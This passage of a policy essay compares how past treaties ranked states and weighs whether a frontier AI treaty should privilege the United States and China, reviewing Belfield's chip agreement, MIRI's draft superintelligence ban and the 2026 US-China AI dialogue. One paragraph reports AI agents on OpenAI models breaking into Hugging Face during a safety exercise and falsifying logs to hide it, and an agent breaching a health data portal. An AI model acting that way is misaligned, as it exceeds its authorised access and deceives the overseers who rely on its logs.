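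The parties then used the list to decide which countries would have binding targets. In Berlin in 1995, they agreed that the next round of talks would bring no new commitments for countries outside Annex I. Under Article 3(1) of the Kyoto Protocol (1997), "the Parties included in Annex I shall, individually or jointly, ensure" that their emissions stay within assigned amounts. These limits were meant to cut the group's total emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. China, India and Brazil were outside Annex I and had no targets.

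On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference ended, the US Senate passed a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel by 95 votes to 0. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that limited the emissions of Annex I countries unless the agreement also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. President Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India.

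When the convention opened for signature, China emitted roughly half as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as the United States. It overtook the United States around 2006, a year after the protocol came into force, and by 2015 it emitted nearly twice as much. This does not make the original list unfair, since the average Chinese person emitted much less than the average American throughout, and the industrialised countries had put far more carbon dioxide into the atmosphere since the nineteenth century. But an agreement that left the largest emitter without a target could do little to limit total emissions, and governments in Annex I found it increasingly hard to defend at home.

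Canada announced its withdrawal from the protocol in 2011. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020 and covered around 15 percent of world emissions. The amendment that created this period entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

Turkey had the opposite problem from China. As an OECD member it was in both annexes, although it was much poorer than most of the others, and it stayed out of the convention rather than accept a duty to finance developing countries. In Marrakesh in 2001, the parties agreed to delete it from Annex II and invited members to recognise its "special circumstances". Turkey joined in 2004. It remained in Annex I but never had a Kyoto target, because it had not been a party when the others negotiated theirs. A later request to leave Annex I failed. The parties could correct the list for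 one country whose departure made little difference to the rest, but they never agreed on a general rule that would also have added countries.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not use the annexes. Under Article 4(2), every party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain successive nationally determined contributions", so each government chooses its own target. Article 4(4) adds that developed countries "should continue taking the lead" but does not list them. The main exception is finance, which developed countries must still provide and other countries are only encouraged to provide.

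China and the United States, which had announced their climate goals together in November 2014, both joined the Paris Agreement. The drawback is that no country has to accept a target it dislikes or is legally bound to meet the one it chose. The Senate's complaint was only one of several obstacles to American participation, and dropping the list did not keep the United States in the agreement. It left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

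### The developing-country delay in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under the current rule in UNEP's *Article 5*, some developing countries are "entitled to delay for ten years" their compliance with the main controls, to meet their basic domestic needs. A developing country qualifies if its consumption of the listed chemicals is "less than 0.3 kilograms per capita" on the day the protocol enters into force for it, or at any later time "until 1 January 1999". The original wording, which UNEP also publishes, had no calendar date and allowed ten years from the protocol's entry into force on 1 January 1989, which gives the same day.

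This cut-off was set in the future, which in the NPT would have encouraged countries to test before the date. Here, a government that wanted to qualify had to keep its consumption low, which was also the protocol's aim. After qualifying, however, a country could let its consumption grow for a while under the 0.3-kilogram ceiling.

Industrialised countries had to end nearly all production and consumption of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010, when the delay ended on schedule. Developing countries are still a separate class, with later deadlines for newer chemicals, including the HFCs that a 2016 amendment brought under control. But each exemption has an end date, and membership of the class can change. The parties admitted South Africa in 1997, and Slovenia left at its own request in 2000.

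*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also lets countries outside Article 5 add the output of certain new plants to their permitted production. The plants had to be "under construction, or contracted for, prior to 16 September 1987", the day of signature, and included in national legislation before 1 January that year. The clause suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included such plants. Like Hughes's allowance for half-built ships, it gave credit for investment already under way but not for new plans.

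China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, both only after the parties had agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund for the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. India had refused the NPT as discriminatory, but it accepted this treaty, which also had two classes of member. Here India was in the class with the lighter duties, the difference was temporary, and richer countries paid for the transition.

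During the 1990s China became the largest producer and consumer of CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol too faced a rising power whose obligations were light for its size. The treaty survived because its text already set a date for ending the difference. China closed its CFC plants in 2007, ahead of the deadline. Scientists later traced new emissions of one banned CFC partly to eastern China, and these fell sharply after other governments and researchers drew attention to them. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

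The expiring tier was only one reason for this success. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes soon became available, and parties had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Giving up CFCs also did not weaken a country against its rivals, as giving up battleships might have.

### A date that adds duties

A United Nations conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, and it came into force on 22 January 2021. Its basic ban, in Article 1, forbids every party to develop, test, possess or use nuclear weapons, so the treaty has no class of permitted possessors.

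The date appears in Article 4, on disarmament. The first paragraph covers any state that "after 7 July 2017 owned, possessed or controlled nuclear weapons" and eliminated its programme before joining. Such a state must cooperate with an international authority that will verify the elimination, and must accept IAEA safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state that joins while it still has weapons must destroy them under a timetable, which the parties limited to ten years in 2022. Other members need only keep the safeguards they already had, or accept the standard agreement if they had none.

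The duties therefore apply only to recent possessors. South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs long before 2017, joined in 2019 without any new verification of its old programme. It still had to declare the programme, because the duty to declare has no cut-off. A state that had weapons in 2018 and scrapped them before joining would still face inspection. Unlike the 1967 date, which gave a privilege to states that had already exploded a bomb, this date brings extra scrutiny to states that possessed weapons after it.

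There is no evidence yet of how well this works. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and no member falls under Article 4(1). On the day of adoption, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They objected to the ban itself, which they considered incompatible with nuclear deterrence, so a different date would not have changed their minds. The treaty avoids the charge of discrimination by offering the strongest states no privileges, and so far they have responded by not joining.

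### Who left when the balance changed

Japan, the rising power, left the naval system because it had the smaller allowance. In the climate case, the United States, an established power, refused the arrangement because the list bound it and spared China. Both arrangements had a frozen classification and no agreed way to update it, and in each case the government it had come to burden gave it up.

An expiry date does not necessarily save an agreement that ranks its parties. The Washington Naval Treaty in effect had one, since any party could end it after 1936, and Japan used that right to get rid of the naval ratios. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties had agreed in advance that developing countries would take on the same controls as everyone else after a delay. The parties to the Washington treaty had agreed only to meet again.

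| Agreement | Who gains from the date or list | Can a state enter or leave the tier? | Does it expire? | Shift in power it met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The United States and Britain, with the largest allowances | No, except by agreement of all five | Any power could end the treaty from 31 December 1936 with two years' notice | Japan's rise and its turn to expansion | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed in 1936 |
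| Climate convention annexes, 1992, and Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Countries left off the list | Yes, but only with the consent of the country concerned | The list has no end date; Kyoto's targets ended in 2020 | China became the largest emitter | The United States stayed out of Kyoto, and Paris replaced the listed targets with self-chosen ones |
| Montreal Protocol, Article 5 | Developing countries with low consumption | Yes, through the consumption test until 1999 and by decision of the parties | Yes, chemical by chemical | China became the largest CFC producer | Developing countries had to end CFC use by 2010, and membership became universal |
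| Prohibition Treaty, 2017 | No state gains; possession after the date brings extra verification | A state enters by having had weapons after the date and giving them up before joining | No end date | None so far, as no nuclear-armed state has joined | Untested |

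## The case for privileged states in a frontier AI treaty

A frontier AI treaty that treated every party alike, as the prohibition treaty does, could also fail to attract the governments it most needed, above all the United States and China. The alternative is an agreement that the leading states design and run, and that gives them an advantage over other states. Its supporters can argue that it would be easier to verify and quicker to negotiate, and that the world is safer if few countries can build the most dangerous systems.

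### What a small group could do

Training a frontier model takes so much equipment that few companies can attempt it. The usual measure of a model's scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts training compute at 2 × 10²¹ for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold rise. Belfield, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thought another rise of the same size was possible by 2030. A data centre for such a run would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and would be hard to hide.

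He concludes that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. Chip production is even more concentrated, and many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, located in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods (those with civil and military uses) that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

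These figures support inspecting a few places, but not privileging the states where those places are. A treaty with 190 parties could inspect the same ten companies. The AI sites that most need inspecting are in the states that would be first in line for privileged status, so a treaty that exempted its privileged states from safeguards, as the NPT does, would miss nearly all the sites that matter.

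Speed is a better argument for a small group. Two governments drafted the NPT's central articles, and the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 largely on its own. The other chip-making countries cooperated later. But this speed came from leaving China out. Belfield accepts that a forum containing all the main frontier AI states could reduce the risk that one of them undercuts the others on safety, and a group of American allies cannot do that.

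The remaining argument, also made by defenders of the 1967 list, is that each new holder of a dangerous technology adds to the risk. Belfield adds that a state with no rules could set itself up as a "compute haven", like a tax haven, and attract companies that wanted to avoid regulation elsewhere. Models from such a state could harm countries that had regulated their own companies carefully.

Limiting frontier AI to a few developers makes the world safer only if they can control what they build. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company met the third of five security levels that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had defined for protecting models, so none could be confident of stopping a criminal gang or a dishonest employee from stealing one. Two alarming incidents in 2026 also started inside a leading American company, OpenAI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*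 recounts how nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, ran on OpenAI's models and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A treaty that confined frontier AI to the United States and a few other countries would not have prevented either incident.

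### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan begins with national law. Companies would have to tell their government before starting a training run above a threshold, which was around 10²⁶ FLOP at the time. Regulators would raise the threshold over time so that it applied only to the largest models. Later, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment, protect their models against theft, report how their data centres used their chips and share safety test results before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would turn these national rules into common safeguards and check that states applied them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would then refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply.

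The checks could be fairly light. A registry that tracked each chip from factory to data centre could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the work itself. Inspectors visiting a data centre could check only a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. Belfield expects such visits to come late, since the IAEA had no model agreement for its full inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

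He calls the Secure Chips Agreement an NPT for AI, but it borrows only the export rule in Article III, not the cut-off date in Article IX. A state would qualify by what it does now, and one that failed could change its rules and ask the members to reassess it, so the tier is open. Nuclear suppliers offered India similar terms after 1992, but the five nuclear-weapon States did not have to meet them. Under the agreement, the exporting states would have to apply the safeguards too, so on paper nobody is exempt.

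In practice the chip-making countries would have the advantage. The agreement's only penalty is to withhold chips, which is a weak threat against a country whose companies design them. Five of the six companies in the proposed registry are American. The sixth, TSMC, is Taiwanese. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and Beijing would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as one.

Belfield also doubts that China would join the agency at first. He cites hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. For the largest training runs, he proposes an American-led partnership of companies and allied governments. If the agency and the partnership both came about, a certified country could buy advanced chips, but the most powerful models would come from the partnership.

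Countries outside that project would get access to chips once they qualified, and some share of the benefits. In Belfield's proposal, the agency would promote research and spread access to AI as well as carry out inspections. He cites suggestions by Anne Bouverot, the head of France's AI summit, for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. These were only suggestions, whereas the export ban would take effect on the first day.

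He admits that critics could attack the agreement on the same grounds as the NPT, for unfairly dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He expects resentment from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips but had no effective rules for frontier AI. He replies that the division already exists. The American controls shut China out altogether, while under his agreement an excluded country would at least know what it had to do to get in.

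That answer is somewhat weaker now because the controls have changed. By November 2026 Washington was licensing sales to China of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. But Belfield is right that a published test would be fairer than licences that one government can grant or refuse as it likes.

China's response to those licences is a greater problem for the plan. Belfield's agreement depends on countries needing a steady supply of foreign chips, because chips soon become outdated and nobody can stockpile enough to keep up. But the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, control over the chip supply still provides leverage for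 now, but using it gives China a reason to stop relying on foreign chips. The plan also assumes that better models will keep needing more compute. Belfield concedes that cheaper training methods, or training spread over many small sites, would make the plan much less attractive.

### Superpowers, democracies and companies

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the strongest AI states can already deter one another, because a state that bid for sole dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this account, a state belongs to the leading group as long as it can threaten the others' projects, so the group needs no cut-off date or certificate.

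The non-proliferation part of their strategy targets what they call rogue actors, including terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, guard the trained parameters of powerful models against theft, and make the models harder to misuse. The United States and China could both support this without trusting each other much, as Washington and Moscow did in the 1960s. Countries outside the leading group would gain some protection from AI-assisted attacks but would have no say in the arrangement and no stated way to join it.

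Wang has since cast doubt on whether the leading states could control such systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on 22 November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If he is right, limiting superintelligence to a few states would not make it safe.

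Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguishes between states by their form of government. In a January 2026 essay he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. He supported controls on chip exports to China. A treaty that used this test would need someone to judge which governments were democratic, which is far harder than establishing whether a state had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. Some governments would also change class after an election or a coup.

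Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is mainly about slowing AI development. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. None of these steps requires a cut-off date or a ranking of states, but companies already at the frontier would have the most influence over the pace, and those behind might find it harder to catch up. Any privilege would belong first to a few companies, most of them American, and only indirectly to their governments.

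### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised the two governments against treating the dialogue as arms control. They wanted technical experts to exchange good practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, with export controls kept off the agenda. They also urged both sides to send technical experts along with senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

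During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua used the plainer term "artificial intelligence".

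The governments also gave different accounts of when the talks began. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the lead trade negotiators, had already held a first session. The American side called the November talks the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing was probably counting an exchange during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September, but Washington did not regard that exchange as a formal session.

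Bessent's list of possible topics included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. He later added methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The concern about weapons is the closest the talks come to non-proliferation, and it matches what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed.

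The incident channel needs more work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on incidents that injure people or cause grave economic damage, such as an AI system mistakenly attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close.

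Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Afterwards Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA notes that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. By 28 November neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

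It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Accounts of the Shenzhen summit in KJZZ, VOA and The Straits Times mention no separate session. But Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

The dialogue between the United States and China gives neither government any right that other states lack. Unlike the American and Soviet negotiators of the 1960s, the two governments have published no draft treaty, and they disagree about who should take part in negotiations. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, while Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

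Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of September might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He thought China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up. A government that believes this has little reason to sign a treaty that fixes the present order, unless the treaty places it among the privileged states.

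The United States has meanwhile continued to rank countries through its own export rules, as it did with the tiers it announced in January 2025. On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

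## The case for one rule for all states in a frontier AI treaty

Opponents of a privileged tier for frontier AI have two main reasons. Some governments and commentators object that two countries would write the rules for everybody else and keep most of the benefits. Some safety researchers object that an AI system nobody can control would be just as dangerous in a privileged state as anywhere else. Both groups favour one rule for all states, but the governments and commentators mostly want wider access to AI, while the safety researchers want to stop everyone from building the most powerful systems.

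### What India and China say about equal access

Prime Minister Modi set out India's official view in February 2025, when he co-chaired an AI summit in Paris. He said that governing AI also means giving everyone access to it, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, summarizes the government's view in stronger terms than Modi used, saying India has long argued that governance "must not become a device for freezing the capability gap".

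China's official position goes further on paper. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. A right to develop AI, as well as to use it, would rule out both any tier of licensed developers and the American chip controls.

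China is also one of the two countries most likely to be in any upper tier. At the Washington summit of September 2026, Xi said that China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Tribune's writer thinks Beijing is happy to sound responsible "while conceding nothing on capability". Some scepticism is reasonable, because China criticised the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then joined it in the upper tier.

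The Tribune article mainly objects that other countries have no say. It accepts that the US–China dialogue may reduce the risk of miscalculation between the two, but warns that the talks could grow into an effort to set rules for everyone. India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains, and has stayed out of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The article argues that competition between Washington and Beijing for markets gives India some leverage, and that India should use it now to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the definitions and present them to the world as fact.

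This resembles India's old case against the 1967 date, but no government appears to have made the comparison in public. Neither Modi's speech nor the Chinese initiative mentions the treaty. The Tribune article uses two other nuclear comparisons, the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 and the IAEA. The warning about the treaty comes from researchers, including Belfield, who raised it as an objection to his own proposal. India may not want to revive the argument, since it has spent two decades seeking recognition as a responsible nuclear power.

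### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The broadest official statement came from smaller powers. On 21 September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. Eleven of the countries are European (Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain). The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

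None of the nine nuclear-armed states signed at the launch. The states that signed included South Africa and Kazakhstan, which had both given up nuclear weapons, and the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield had expected to resent an agreement controlled by the chip-exporting countries.

The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
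- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

These requests contain no privileged class. What would bring states together is the capability of a model, wherever a company had built it.

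The signatories also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This is less than India or China asks for, because a country can have the benefits of AI without the right to build frontier models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's preamble makes a similar promise about the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, but the treaty has two classes of state. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's own foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, argued that Europe must have enough computing power, trusted infrastructure and expertise when markets or politics fail. She added that this had nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. A treaty with privileged states could satisfy her if it guaranteed supply.

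Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told *Politico* that he too would personally like a body of that kind within the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could serve a treaty with either equal or unequal duties for states, because the unequal inspection duties in the nuclear case come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and not from the IAEA itself.

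The Call is not binding. It sets no thresholds and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Stubb left the form of the institution open so that people who distrust the United Nations would not reject the idea, and he hopes that the United States and China will eventually join. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and computer-crime laws against the developers, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His objection is good in the short term, but European law can do little about a model that a company trains and uses entirely outside Europe.

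A second appeal followed from Paris on 9 November and drew in some of the countries missing in September. President Macron brought together governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Britain's prime minister took part and promised to put AI at the forefront of the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister supported more exchanges on assessing risk but said that states might monitor models in different ways, a position that falls short of one rule for all states.

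Others had already asked for a binding version. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" that AI must not cross. They asked governments to agree on the lines by the end of 2026 and to hold all advanced AI providers to shared thresholds. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* judged at the time that the statement was unlikely to change much, largely because the American government opposed such rules. By late November 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines.

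### A ban on systems that nobody can control

The safety argument concerns artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed people at every intellectual task. If such a system escaped its developers' control, the danger would be the same whichever government had licensed them. A treaty that let a few states build one would therefore still allow the accident it was meant to prevent.

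The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards this as the likely result of present methods, has turned the argument into a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning every party from building superintelligence or letting anyone in its territory do so. The ban would last until researchers know how to make such a system safe, which could take decades. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

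The draft treaty is partly modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty was meant to limit an existing threat, whereas the draft would prevent one from arising. This is a good reason to have the same rule for all states, because no state has a superintelligence to give up.

A privileged tier makes some sense if the main danger is misuse by terrorists or hostile governments, but if it is loss of control, an exemption for anyone defeats the purpose. MIRI's view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome is at the pessimistic end of expert opinion. Scher and colleagues reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 percent, and that governments would not accept a risk of that size in any other field.

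Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The draft therefore limits training compute:

- New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would be free of controls.
- Companies could go on training a model that existed before the agreement, a step known as post-training, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

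The ceiling is very low, at a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4 and a hundredth of the level at which he would only require companies to notify their governments. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the state of the art to leave a margin for better algorithms.

To stop secret training, every party would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not easily break the ban. But the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year as algorithms improve, so the draft also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more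 capable or much cheaper to train. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

### Equal limits under two governments

Every party would face the same limits, but the United States and China would run the agreement. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. A monitored training run in any country would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An Indian laboratory training a medium-sized model would therefore need the consent of both governments.

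| | United States and China | Other parties | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned | Parties may respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force |
| Buying AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Buying chip-making equipment | Needs the council's consensus | Needs the council's consensus | Normally refused |
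| Changing the rules | Each has a veto | Can join council discussions if invited, and help define banned research | No role |
| Models trained before the agreement | May keep running them | May keep running them | May keep running them, but can hardly buy new chips |

Ordinary parties to the draft would have less formal power than non-nuclear-weapon States have under the NPT. Those states can at least vote on amendments, whereas the council could amend the draft by consensus alone, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026. Scher and colleagues liken the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, most of them non-nuclear-weapon States.

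MIRI defends the small council on the grounds that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a body with few members can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Other powerful countries could negotiate their way in, though MIRI says the council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the United States and China. MIRI does not dwell on a weakness of a two-member council. A quarrel between Washington and Beijing would prevent it from approving any challenge inspection (a short-notice check on a suspected site), even one that a third country had urgently requested.

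These powers are not essential to the cap. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, carries another version. Its *Article IV* has the same thresholds, but an international agency would approve training runs, and no American or Chinese inspector would have to sign. Exceptions for safe uses would need a two-thirds vote of the council. The agency would share information about a declared run with governments only if it found a violation, whereas the draft requires the technical body to give Washington and Beijing everything it learns. A country worried about espionage would have good reason to prefer the book's version.

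States that refused to join would fare much worse than India did outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make such chips, and would sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation. Scher and colleagues add that parties could also stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. If a state outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and, after other methods had failed or in an emergency, carry out limited cyber or military attacks. The council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate.

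Under the draft, a government can stay out of the agreement but still may not do what it prohibits. This is consistent on MIRI's assumptions, because one refusal could endanger everyone. But the best answer to the charge that the nuclear treaty discriminates is that no state had to sign it, and defenders of the draft could not give that answer.

### What the leaders would keep

The agreement's effect on each state would also depend on what that state had done before it came into force. A company that had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP could keep running it and selling access, but no company could train another. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025 and describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier development. Although the draft names no privileged states, those two would keep most of the best models.

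The cap would then make the gap hard to close. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a newcomer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could, in under three years, match a model trained with twenty times as much. The research ban would have to stop that progress, because it would eventually let somebody reach superintelligence below the cap, but stopping it would also freeze the ranking.

The rules on chips would have a similar effect. Owners could keep their existing chips, and those in large data centres could stay where they were, as long as inspectors could monitor them. The council could also limit yearly production to what was needed to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. A country with many data centres would keep its advantage, while a country that had not built them yet would depend on how much expansion the council considered modest.

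This ranking would still be milder than the nuclear treaty's. Nuclear-weapon States may improve their arsenals and build more, whereas the leading AI states could only lightly retrain their existing models. Software is also easy to copy. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both exceeded the proposed cap, and both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Countries without a frontier developer could use the best open-weight models released before the agreement, so the frozen advantage would come from models that companies had kept private.

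Scher and colleagues do not directly answer the objection that a uniform cap can freeze a ranking. They do explain why existing models could stay in use. Once a company has published a model, nobody can realistically stop others from using it, although inspectors can prevent large changes to it. That does not justify leaving private models in use, because under the draft inspectors would monitor activity on every large cluster and could presumably check that a company had stopped running a particular model. The stronger reason is that Scher and colleagues want to preserve the benefits of AI that they consider safe.

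They instead see the United States as losing out, and list among the drawbacks that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Both claims can be true. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead over China, which they estimated at about six months. But both countries were further ahead of everyone else, and the cap would preserve that larger gap.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of limits set below what the strongest powers already had. But that treaty made the powers scrap ships, and their draft does not require anyone to scrap models or chips. A stricter and more equal agreement could make companies withdraw private models above the cap or offer them to all parties on the same terms. None of the draft's fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, requires either. Withdrawal would be hard to verify completely, because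 a company could hide a copy. Giving every party a copy would create more places to steal the models from, although access over the internet would avoid much of that risk.

### Whether the leading states would accept equal limits

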